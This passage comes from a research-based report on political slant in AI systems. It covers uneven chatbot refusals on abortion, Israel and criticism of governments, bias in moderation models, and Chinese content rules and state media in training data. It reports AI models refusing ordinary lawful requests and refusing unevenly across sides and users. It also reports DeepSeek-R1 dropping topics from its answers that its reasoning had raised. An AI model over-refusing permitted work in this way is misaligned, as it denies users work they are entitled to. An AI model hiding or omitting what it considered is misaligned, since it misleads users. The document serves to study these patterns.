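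These repeats show that GPT-4.1 was regularly refusing abortion pages by September. They are weaker evidence of a change, because nobody had run the same pages 100 times in August. The result for "Anti-abortion movements" shows how misleading a single run can be. Across all the regular runs, GPT-4.1 repeated 173 pages on some runs and refused them on others. The same was true of 62 pages for GPT-5, but only seven in English and three in Chinese for DeepSeek. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals on abortion "did likely increase", which seems fair. They report no similar check for Israel, and GPT-4.1's overall refusal rate was also rising at the time, from 3.6% to 5.1%.

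They acknowledge that their explanations are guesses. For Israel they suggest outside pressure during the Gaza ceasefire talks, or a policy that OpenAI was testing on one model. For abortion they point to a Texas bill allowing private lawsuits against people who supply abortion pills, which passed on 3 September. The dates fit, but generally stricter rules on medical instructions would also lead to refusals of pages that mention doses. The abortion refusals also did not obviously favour either side, since they covered the pages on both the procedure and the anti-abortion movement.

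### The same refusal rate with a different slant

Even a refusal rate of 1% or 2% can do harm if the refusals fall mostly on one side. Suppose two chatbots each receive 500 requests for a leaflet supporting rent caps and 500 for a leaflet opposing them, and each refuses 40 requests, or 4% overall. Chatbot A refuses 20 on each side. Chatbot B refuses 38 supporting leaflets (7.6%) and two opposing ones (0.4%), so a supporter of caps is 19 times as likely to be refused. To chatbot B's users, arguing against caps would look like an ordinary writing task, and arguing for them would look slightly improper. If the numbers were swapped, the case against caps would look improper instead.

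A partial answer can have this effect even without a refusal. If a tenant asks for the cases for and against rent caps and gets a full argument against them but only a cautious paragraph in favour, she may conclude that there is little to be said for them.

Models that refuse about equally often can differ in how consistently they refuse. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested models with matched pairs of prompts about international conflicts. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B fully refused 21.1% of the prompts, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B refused 22.2%. But the OpenAI model refused only one of the two prompts in 3.8% of pairs, while Qwen did so in 18.0%. These one-sided refusals need not all affect the same country, so the figures measure inconsistency more directly than preference.

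Many bias audits discard refusals before scoring the answers, so they would miss a difference in how often a model refuses. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice on three small models, using prompts about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions in situations such as renting a room. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. The other two models refused none. The study then restored the refusals and applied seven bias measures, including word lists and AI judges. None identified the gap in refusals, and several made the group with more refusals look better treated than before, because a polite refusal contains nothing offensive. One word list reported a bigger gap between the groups, but only because it split "can't" in two and counted "can" as a hurtful word.

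A better word list or a smarter judge would not fix this, because each measure scores one answer at a time and the unfairness shows only when answers are compared across groups. Kashif and colleagues recommend publishing each group's refusal rate alongside its content scores. Refusals must also be counted carefully. In a second set of answers, their search at first missed 20 refusals that used a curly apostrophe in "can't", which shrank the ratio between the two groups from 1.76 to 1.15.

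### Company rules and "intellectual freedom"

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, compares chatbots' written rules with what the chatbots will write. Its first report, *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (February 2024), found that six chatbots' policies on hate speech and misinformation fell short of international human rights standards. The chatbots also refused more than 40% of the test prompts, according to an excerpt on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, and would often argue only one side of a topic. The report called its evidence of this one-sidedness anecdotal. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names two of the topics as transgender athletes and the power of white Protestants in the United States.

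For the next edition, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) gave each of eight models 64 lawful but controversial prompts. Of these, 24 asked for the arguments behind a position and 40 asked for a Facebook post promoting one. The table shows the share of prompts each model accepted.

| Model | Arguments | Facebook posts | All prompts | Same company in February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
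| Grok 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | not reported |
| Llama 4 | 100% | 93% | 95% | not reported |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 75% | 40% | 53% | not reported |

The American and French models would all explain any position, and refused only when a user wanted help promoting one. Google's and Anthropic's rates roughly doubled from 2024, but small changes mean little because the set of prompts had grown and each model was given each prompt only once. The rates combine prompts from opposing sides, so they cannot show whether the one-sidedness reported in 2024 has gone.

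The written rules had improved less. Google banned "hatred or hate speech" but did not list the groups it meant to protect, and DeepSeek banned "offensive" and "vulgar" content. Only xAI had no rules on hate speech or disinformation. But vague rules do not necessarily lead to many refusals. Google, OpenAI and Mistral each scored 4 out of 16 for their terms and policies, yet their models accepted 91%, 80% and 95% of the prompts. Anthropic scored 7, and its model accepted fewer prompts than any of those three. What a model refuses evidently depends on training and guidance that are not in the published rules.

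In the meantime, OpenAI had revised the document that sets out how its models should behave, and it announced the change in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* on 12 February 2025. The new version embraced "intellectual freedom", which OpenAI explained as meaning that no idea is inherently off limits for discussion as long as the model isn't causing significant harm. It kept the bans on detailed bomb-making instructions and on violating people's privacy. Dai and colleagues note that the announcement came shortly after a change of US administration, but the timing does not establish a motive.

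The effect on refusals is hard to isolate. GPT-5 accepted more prompts in 2025 than OpenAI's model had in 2024, but acceptance rose more for Google's and Anthropic's models over the same period. AI Watchman doesn't resolve the question because its tests of OpenAI's chat models began months after the announcement.

### Refusals on newer models

Abortion still stands out in tests of later models. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models political prompts along with a biography of the supposed user. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of the abortion prompts, compared with 30% for Gemini and 17% for GPT-6 Luna. Controversy alone does not explain Haiku's refusals, since it refused only 4.5% of prompts on Gaza and 2.5% on Ukraine.

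Refusals can also depend on who is asking. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. In most conversations, the user revealed a view in small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in roughly 17 of 50 conversations (35%) with strongly conservative users and almost never with anyone else, but it did not shift its position towards theirs. Google's Gemma 4 declined to take a position with any user, while GPT-5.5 answered most users and moved towards their views.

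Timoneda counts a balanced survey of the arguments as a refusal if it takes no position. His figures therefore measure which users were given the model's position, and users who weren't may still have received a good explanation. The unequal treatment still matters because no user could detect it from a single conversation. He also points out that neither OpenAI's Model Spec nor Anthropic's published statement on even-handedness covers how to treat a user whose politics the model has inferred, so the pattern is hard to trace to a written rule.

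The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) compared how often models refuse to criticise different governments. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from five companies for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% about countries that restrict it, even though the Board sent the requests from Australia. A model sometimes cited a general policy against criticising named leaders such as Xi Jinping, but would then write a flyer against Donald Trump or King Charles. The Board could not determine the cause, which might be the training data, alignment training or deliberate restrictions.

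### When a refusal prevents harm

Few critics of refusals want to abolish them. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues call safeguards "natural and necessary" because people could use a chatbot to incite violence or produce child sexual abuse material. Bomb instructions are dangerous whatever the politics of the person asking, and refusing to give them does not deprive any side of a public debate of its arguments. A chatbot that refuses to praise Nazism also does not normalise a viewpoint in the sense used here, because informed people do not disagree about whether Nazism deserves praise.

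Unequal refusal rates can be legitimate when the requests differ in risk. Protesting is more dangerous under some governments than others, and when the models in the Oversight Board's study advised against protesting in restrictive countries, they often cited legal and physical risks. Those risks are a good reason to add a warning to a flyer but a weaker reason to refuse to write it, especially for a user in Australia.

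A similar distinction applies to the abortion pages. A wrong dose can injure someone, so a developer might reasonably keep a chatbot from reciting doses, provided that the same rule covers other medicines. In AI Watchman's September run, GPT-5 declined to repeat "History of abortion", but under such a rule it could have repeated the page without the risky details and noted that it had removed them.

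## Moderation: language models judging what counts as hateful

Developers also sell language models as moderators that read social media posts and help decide which stay up. A chatbot user knows when a request has been refused, but when a platform removes a post, other readers usually see no sign of it. Uneven removals, like uneven refusals, can therefore make one side of an argument look like general opinion.

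### From a written policy to a removed post

Platforms start with written policies, which have grown long. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 3,014 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky, 9,412 in X's, 10,643 in TikTok's and 26,298 in Meta's. Each policy contains a list of labels with short definitions, a statement of principles, and detailed rules with exceptions. Bluesky's labels include "rude", "intolerance" and "threat". A human or machine moderator has to give each post a label or pass it as safe.

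Models given only the label definitions flagged far more posts than human reviewers did, and adding the detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts they flagged. Someone whose joke falls under an exception therefore depends on the platform to include that exception in the prompt.

Many classifiers give each post a score between 0 and 1, and the platform picks a threshold above which it removes the post or sends it to a human reviewer. A lower threshold catches more hateful posts but also more harmless ones. Suppose two groups each write 1,000 harmless posts, and the classifier has learned to associate a word common in group B's everyday speech with abuse. More of group B's harmless posts are then likely to score above the threshold.

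| Score | Group A's harmless posts | Group B's harmless posts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 950 | 800 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 30 | 120 |
| Above 0.6 | 20 | 80 |

With a threshold of 0.4, the platform removes 50 of group A's harmless posts (5%) and 200 of group B's (20%). Raising the threshold to 0.6 lowers these rates to 2% and 8%, but group B's rate is still four times group A's, and more hateful posts stay up. If group B writes a tenth of all harmless posts, the platform removes 2.6% of harmless posts overall at 0.6, an average that doesn't show group B's 8% rate. A separate threshold for group B could close the gap, but the platform would have to know who belonged to it.

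### How bias gets into the labels

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that several widely used datasets linked features of African American English with toxicity. Models trained on them were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect, or by self-identified African Americans, as offensive. Annotators who knew a tweet's dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive, so some of the bias probably came from annotators misreading the dialect.

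In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap and other colleagues looked at annotators' beliefs. More conservative annotators, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. These are average differences, but they mean that a company hiring annotators also chooses a mix of political outlooks, even if it never asks about them. The classifier then learns the outlook of the majority, much as a chatbot does from its raters.

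A general-purpose language model can moderate without a labelled dataset of this kind, but its verdicts can still depend on who seems to be speaking. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) added signs of the speaker's ethnicity to posts and found that some verdicts from four language models flipped.

### A political persona in the prompt

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, tested whether a prompt alone could give a moderation model a political slant. They had six open models answer the Political Compass quiz as each of 200,000 imaginary people, using a short description of each person. For each model, they picked the personas with the most extreme results: 100 from each corner of the compass and, for a separate test, 200 from the far economic left and 200 from the far economic right. They classified personas only by their quiz answers, so some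 placements look odd, such as a "libertarian left" persona described as a sports fan who doesn't follow college basketball.

The models then moderated in character, and in the main test they were instructed to judge strictly from the persona's perspective, including its likely biases. Three text models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 32B) judged 10,000 statements, some of them hate speech against groups such as women, Muslims or white people. Three models that can also read images (Idefics3 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL) judged 458 memes. The text models also judged 688 Reddit posts aimed at political groups, all labelled "hateful" in the original dataset.

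Overall accuracy hardly changed with personas. Averaged over the corner personas, Qwen2.5 32B scored 81.3%, compared with 80.8% without a persona, and the larger Llama scored 78.3%, compared with 78.0%. Civelli and colleagues call the changes negligible across the board, but that does not fit the smaller Qwen image model, whose accuracy fell from 63.8% to 57.3%.

Although the averages were stable, what the models flagged changed. The larger Llama flagged 31.5% of the statements with authoritarian-right personas and 36.7% with libertarian-left ones, a difference of about 520 statements. The published error rates imply that roughly 210 of those extra flags were correct and 310 were wrong, so accuracy differed by only one percentage point. Accuracy counts a missed piece of hate speech and a wrongly flagged post as equal mistakes, so it can stay almost the same when a model makes many more of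 one and many fewer of the other.

The Reddit posts brought out a partisan difference. The table shows the share that each Llama model flagged as hateful.

| Target of the post | 8B, left personas | 8B, right personas | 70B, left personas | 70B, right personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wingers | 60.5% | 42.0% | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| Liberals | 66.4% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 51.0% |
| Democrats | 54.8% | 41.5% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
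| Right-wingers | 56.6% | 42.5% | 63.1% | 75.9% |
| Conservatives | 56.2% | 42.0% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| Republicans | 51.2% | 40.6% | 55.5% | 68.0% |

With a left-wing persona, the smaller model flagged more posts regardless of the target. In the larger model, personas on each side were stricter about attacks on their own people, and Qwen2.5 32B showed the same split. Civelli and colleagues suggest that the effect grows with model size, but their evidence comes from only three text models in two families. Every post in this set was labelled hateful, so the results also cannot show whose harmless posts would be removed.

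The models showed bias when prompted to, so the study is not evidence that they lean either way without a persona. A platform is also unlikely to give its moderation model a political persona. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) found that assigning personality types changed hate-speech labels too, which suggests that models react to persona text in general. The more useful finding is that a platform checking only the larger Llama's accuracy could have approved a left-wing or a right-wing version without noticing the difference.

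### The same sentence on seven systems

Switching supplier can also change what a platform treats as hateful. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran more than 1.3 million artificial sentences through seven systems. These were the moderation endpoints of OpenAI and Mistral, four general models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), and Google's Perspective API, a toxicity scorer that many platforms have used. Each hateful sentence combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and one of 55 hostile phrases, sometimes followed by a call to action, so the insults were the same for every group.

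Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 on Perspective to 0.943 on Mistral's endpoint. Attacks on "woke people" averaged 0.943 on Mistral's endpoint and 0.417 on OpenAI's, while attacks on Christians averaged 0.970 and 0.814. Companies can calibrate their scores differently, so the raw gaps may exaggerate the disagreement. But Fasching and Lelkes also worked out the apparent thresholds for flagging a sentence, 0.629 for Mistral and 0.40 for OpenAI. At those thresholds, Mistral's endpoint would have flagged most of the attacks on "woke people", while OpenAI's probably let many through.

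Definitions of hate speech usually cover traits such as race, religion and sexual orientation, and often leave out political opinion. The scores roughly fit such a definition. Across all seven systems, attacks based on sexual orientation averaged 0.822 and attacks based on ideology averaged 0.557. Leaving out political opinion is contestable, but it applies to conservatives as much as to progressives, so OpenAI's lower score should not be read as hostility to the left.

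The systems also disagreed about positive statements. Mistral's endpoint scored those about white nationalists above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored them at about 0.02. Fasching and Lelkes infer that Mistral's system relied heavily on the group's name and OpenAI's on the sentence's tone. Either approach could be defended, depending on whether the platform's policy bans praise for such groups.

Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection, are even harder to classify. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight newer systems, along with Perspective, on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five annotators from the relevant community had judged each post. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Overall scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and for the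 n-word nearly every system scored below zero. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been more accurate than every system except GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model, which beat that baseline only when the prompt included extra definitions.

The test was demanding because the annotators assumed that the writer belonged to the group, which a platform often cannot know. The worst performer, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use, but its developers built it mainly to screen conversations with chatbots. Still, a system that cannot distinguish affection from abuse will remove ordinary conversation. In this test, the errors were most common for language that Black communities had reclaimed.

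### Partisan posts labelled neutral

Researchers also use language models to sort posts by the side they take, and a model can mislabel a partisan post as "neutral". In *A bias towards neutrality?*, Rogers and Zhang (2025) suspected that guardrails, the training and instructions that keep a chatbot inoffensive, push models towards that label.

Rogers and Zhang had earlier collected over 14,000 posts about the war in Ukraine from Weibo, a Chinese social network. GPT-3.5 labelled most of them neutral, but Rogers and Zhang changed many of the labels to pro-Russian after reading the posts closely with subject experts. For the new study, they gave the same posts and prompt to Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 and Falcon 7B. An earlier experiment had ranked these models by how often they refused to complete openings that invite stereotypes, such as "why are older men". Llama refused most often, followed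 by Mistral, Qwen and Falcon.

All four models labelled most posts neutral, and ranking them by how often they did so gave the same order as the refusal test. That fits the theory, but four models would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in 24. The differences between them were also small. Falcon, which often completed stereotypes offensively, labelled posts neutral nearly as often as Llama did, so the strength of the guardrails seems to explain little of the result.

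The prompt may explain more, because it defined neutral posts as factual updates that do not assign blame. One post that the experts classed as pro-Russian reported that Hungary refused to support sanctions on Russian nuclear energy, which on its own is a factual update. It becomes partisan when an account publishes only facts of this kind, but a model classifying one post at a time cannot detect that pattern. The experts' labels are also imperfect, since the experts corrected GPT-3.5's output instead of labelling the posts from scratch.

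Whatever the cause, the experts' labels showed Chinese social media amplifying Russian propaganda, while the models' labels showed mostly neutral coverage. A platform that relied on the models would present one side's account of a war as plain news.

### Human moderators and written rules

Defenders of automated moderation can fairly reply that people are inconsistent too. Two members of Majumdar's team independently labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts and agreed well (kappa 0.81). But even with a 3,000-word policy, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 disagreed on some posts, and two team members who reviewed such posts agreed much less about which model had made the better decision (kappa 0.27). Where one model had answered "rude" and the other "safe", the reviewers preferred the same decision 40% of the time. For one obscene remark about Christ, Gemma chose "intolerance" and Qwen "rude"; one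 reviewer accepted both answers and the other preferred Gemma's.

Models may also catch more rule-breaking posts than a platform's existing moderation does. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, Gemini 3.5, given the full policy, found 67% of the posts that broke Bluesky's rules, while Bluesky's own software and human moderators found 12%. However, 45% of Gemini's flags were false alarms, compared with none of Bluesky's. These percentages are rough because fewer than 30 posts in the sample broke the rules.

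The better argument for a written policy is that a tester can run the same model on thousands of pairs of posts, identical except that one says "Democrats" where the other says "Republicans", and count how often the decisions differ. This isn't possible with human moderators, whose decisions vary with the person and the day. But because the model is consistent, any slant it has will affect every post on the platform.

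Rewriting the policy does not always fix a known fault. Chance and Chang amended the policy for ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, to say that reclaimed language was not a violation. The model's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But it also gave lower scores to hateful uses of the slurs, so it had mostly become more lenient. Other systems barely respond to a new policy. Majumdar and colleagues gave the full Bluesky policy to Llama Guard 4, a moderation model with its own built-in list of harms, and it scored only 0.24, compared with 0.44 for the general-purpose model it came from.

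A model's stated reasons do not reliably show whether it followed the policy. Chance and Chang found that models given definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" repeated the wording of those definitions whichever label they chose. *xList-Hate* (2026) proposes a checklist in place of a single verdict, which could at least make it easier to find where two models' judgements differ.

Majumdar and colleagues left political and demographic bias for later work. To test a platform's system properly, outsiders would need to know its model, prompt and threshold. Facebook, Instagram and X do not disclose which models they use, according to the Annenberg School for Communication, though Fasching considers it "highly likely" that they are using or seriously considering systems like the seven in his study.

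## State rules on content: China's requirements and their reach abroad

In China, the state writes part of developers' safety policies and can suspend a chatbot that breaks them. In most other countries, developers write their own safety policies and platforms choose their own moderation models.

### What the 2023 measures require

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video, but not to companies and universities that only develop such technology.

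Article 4 requires these services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", which the Measures do not define. The Communist Party's official list has twelve values, including patriotism, harmony, democracy and the rule of law, and would be hard to turn into a content filter. The article's list of banned content is easier to apply. Some of the bans, such as those on terrorism, obscenity and ethnic hatred, would be familiar to an American company. But the article also bans calls to overturn the socialist system, threats to national unity and content that harms "the nation's image", which an accurate account of a famine or a crackdown can do. The same article requires providers to make their content more accurate, and the Measures do not specify which duty comes first when the two conflict.

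The Measures also require providers that use human data labellers to give them rules that comply with the regulation and train them in their legal duties. The comparisons used to train a reward model are labels of this kind, so the state's priorities can enter a chatbot through its raters. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, retrain the model and report the matter to the authorities. Inspectors can demand an explanation of the training data, the labelling rules and the algorithms.

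Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), counts 611 AI services and 306 apps registered by November 2025.

### Preparing for the regulator

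The Measures set no pass mark, but developers reportedly face a demanding test. According to Ball and Hackemann, who cite a 2024 account by Lin, the CAC requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions that check whether a model gives "safe" answers, and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline. About half of the prompts to be declined concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. These figures are second-hand, and the requirements may have changed since 2024.

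A developer can train a model on the second list by pairing each prompt with a polite refusal, and later test the model on the same prompts. The longer list creates a different incentive, because a model can also satisfy an examiner by giving an answer the examiner approves of. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), quote a Carnegie Endowment report, according to which CAC audits focused on high rates of "appropriate responses" to politically sensitive questions.

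Some control over content happens before training. Ball and Hackemann cite a Financial Times report that Chinese engineers remove problematic text from the training data and compile lists of forbidden keywords. The *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, has also developed a "mainstream values corpus", a collection of approved text for training models. The state can therefore supply training material as well as set rules for models.

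### Refusals, dropped topics and official wording

Pan and Xu tested nine models on 145 questions about Chinese politics, asking each question in 100 separate conversations. They took the topics from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 2.8%.

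One Chinese model wrongly described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons technology. Another, asked about internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall (China's system for blocking foreign websites) and wrote that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law". The answer about Liu is easy to check, but the one about the internet is a better example of viewpoint normalisation because it presents the government's own description as fact.

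Error rates are less clear evidence of censorship. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. But two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, were at about 8%, within the American range. Models also make mistakes on subjects that their training data covers poorly.

Pan and Xu tried to separate the effect of regulation from other causes. If the Chinese text in the training data were the main reason for refusals, a model should refuse far more often in Chinese than in English. All the models refused somewhat more in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. That gap narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, which counts against a general lack of skill or money as the cause. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study that predated the Measures, refused least. This suggests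 that regulation played a part, but it is only one model, and it came from a university group that may have had other priorities. Pan and Xu say their study cannot establish that the regulations caused the refusals. Three of the four Chinese models also date from 2023.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for suppression that a count of refusals would miss. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and programmers who use the model directly receive both the reasoning and the answer. The researchers asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each of 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China. R1 returned an error message or a blank response for only 12 topics (1.9%). For another 72 (11.1%), the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer contained none of its keywords. Neither happened with 20 unrelated topics, such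 as the Suez Canal blockage.

The 1.9% is far below Pan and Xu's 36%, but the two teams counted different things. Pan and Xu counted short apologies such as "I cannot" as refusals. Qiu and colleagues counted only errors and blanks, so a topic that received a stock apology that never named it would be among their 72 dropped topics. Some of what they call "semantic" censorship may therefore be ordinary refusal.

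They also tried to measure omission word by word. They gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, a related model, and treated V3's reply as the answer that R1 should have given. On specific events, "transparency" appeared in V3's reply but not in R1's answer 52 times. On broader themes, R1's answers used "innovation" and "enhance" more often than V3's did, and both are among the words the *People's Daily* uses most.

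This part of the study is weaker. The words most often missing from R1's answers were "comment", "dimension" and "objective". A model uses words like these when planning an answer, so V3 may simply have been responding to the plan. The supposed propaganda words also included "influence" and "face", which are common in any newspaper. V3 is also a poor standard for an uncensored answer because it comes from the same company.

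In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested V3 directly with 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. V3 gave a stock answer praising China 1,296 times (12.9%), 27 times as often as it refused outright (48 times, or 0.5%). Most of the refusals were on the Tiananmen Square massacre. The low total doesn't show that V3 is generally less censored than R1, because the researchers chose only prompts that R1 had censored.

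### State media in the training data

In *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) report six studies of how a government can influence chatbots it does not regulate. They began with two collections of Chinese text: 530,694 newspaper articles traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched for overlapping passages in CulturaX, an open dataset that developers can use to train models.

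About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents (1.64%) matched, roughly 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded official websites would still collect most of the matching text.

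OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers looked for traces of the same state media text in the companies' models. They gave each model the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. The models completed common phrases from the Chinese web no more often.

To test whether such text can change a model's answers, the team continued training Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model originally trained on little Chinese. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers were more pro-government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. The original answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China was a democratic country with a "people's democracy". Ordinary Chinese web pages and other state-controlled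 news on the same events had smaller effects. A model trained on so little Chinese is probably easier to influence than a commercial one, and the researchers acknowledge that they do not know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training.

Next, they asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants read the paired answers, translated into one language, without knowing the original language of each, and chose the one more favourable to the Chinese government. The assistants picked the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they picked it about half the time.

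When an AI judge replaced the assistants, the figures were 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The larger model from each company showed the bigger difference. Questions that real users had asked about Xi or the Communist Party produced the same pattern. These models date from 2023 and 2024, but Waight and colleagues replicated the language comparison on the newest models available when the paper came out.

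The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the country's main language than in English. This is only a correlation, and culture could explain part of it, but the pattern held when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language.

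English-language coverage of China has slants of its own, so English answers are not a neutral standard either. The comparison shows that the answer changes with the language, but not which version is closer to the truth. A bilingual user could notice the difference by asking in both languages, but someone who reads only Chinese or only English would take the one version they get as the plain answer.

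Waight and colleagues believe that the Chinese government's influence on chatbots has so far been "indirect and unintentional", a by-product of propaganda written for human readers, although they did not test for intent. They worry that governments now have a reason to influence chatbots deliberately. A company could publish all its rules without revealing a slant that came from its training text. State media's share of that text grows when independent newspapers charge for access or sue AI companies, since official outlets tend to remain free.

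Their findings are compatible with Pan and Xu's. The language of the question strongly affected how favourably American models described China, but had much less effect on whether a model refused to answer. Training text may mainly shape tone, while the regulations may have more to do with refusals.

### Criticising governments from Australia

The Oversight Board's test included models from both countries. It found that models refused more often to criticise governments that restrict criticism. The Board chose five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). It selected four targets in each place, such as a named leader or a ruling party. In March 2026, it sent seven kinds of request about every target, five times each, and analysed 13,524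 replies. The requests were in English, and the Board turned off the hosting companies' content filters.

Refusal rates for critical flyers and poems differ greatly between models, and the average rates do not show this. The table gives the rates the Board reports for eight of the ten models.

| Model | Places that permit criticism | Places that punish it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
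| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |

Chinese regulation cannot explain most of this, since Meta, Google and Anthropic do not design their policies to protect the Thai king. Local speech laws do not fully explain it either. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer the Board requested against Turkey's President Erdoğan, although Turkey was on the restrictive list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, which has strong protections for speech, compared with 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places. The model may have learned to treat Taiwan as a delicate subject from the way people write about it.

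The Board also asked for yes-or-no opinions, such as whether a leader had done a good job. Answers were more likely to recommend supporting a government if it permitted criticism, so the results do not show a general sympathy for repressive governments. Answers were also more likely to deny that there were good reasons to protest if the government was restrictive. The Board scored these denials as favourable to the government, but 57% of them mentioned risk, and a warning about arrest does not imply approval.

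DeepSeek's answers about its home country were much more one-sided. All 60 of V3.2's answers about China's leaders and institutions were favourable, as were 84% of R1's 56 answers. Grok 4 Fast gave one favourable answer in 60, though it was almost as negative about Chile. The Board reached the DeepSeek models through American cloud companies, so the bias was in the models themselves, not in a filter on DeepSeek's own servers. DeepSeek lets anyone download the models, and a European company that builds a product on one may unknowingly pass on the bias, even though the Measures do not apply to its customers.

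The test covered only ten hand-picked places, and its estimate is imprecise. The odds of refusal were 8.6 times higher for restrictive places, with a plausible range of 2.75 to 27. The Board tested the underlying models instead of the chatbots most people use, where a hidden system prompt might change the result. It also did not vary the language, which Waight and colleagues found to matter. Meta funds the Board through an independent trust but had no part in the research.

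DeepSeek's praise for China fits a wider pattern. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026, Buyl and colleagues asked models from several regions to describe political figures in six languages. The moral judgements in the descriptions varied with the model's region and the language of the question. American models also differed from one another on progressive values. The title is stronger than the evidence, because developers in one country share laws and sources of text as well as beliefs, and comparing answers cannot separate their effects.

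### The same technique under different authority

A refusal to discuss the Tiananmen massacre and a refusal to explain bomb-making can come from the same training procedure. Ball and Hackemann argue that alignment methods work for whatever purpose their owner has, so an observer cannot tell from the technique whether a rule serves safety or censorship.

Who writes the rule matters more. Beijing's rules restrict criticism of the government that wrote them, so that government benefits directly. A company's ban on bomb instructions does not shield the company from criticism, although companies can also write rules that serve their own interests.

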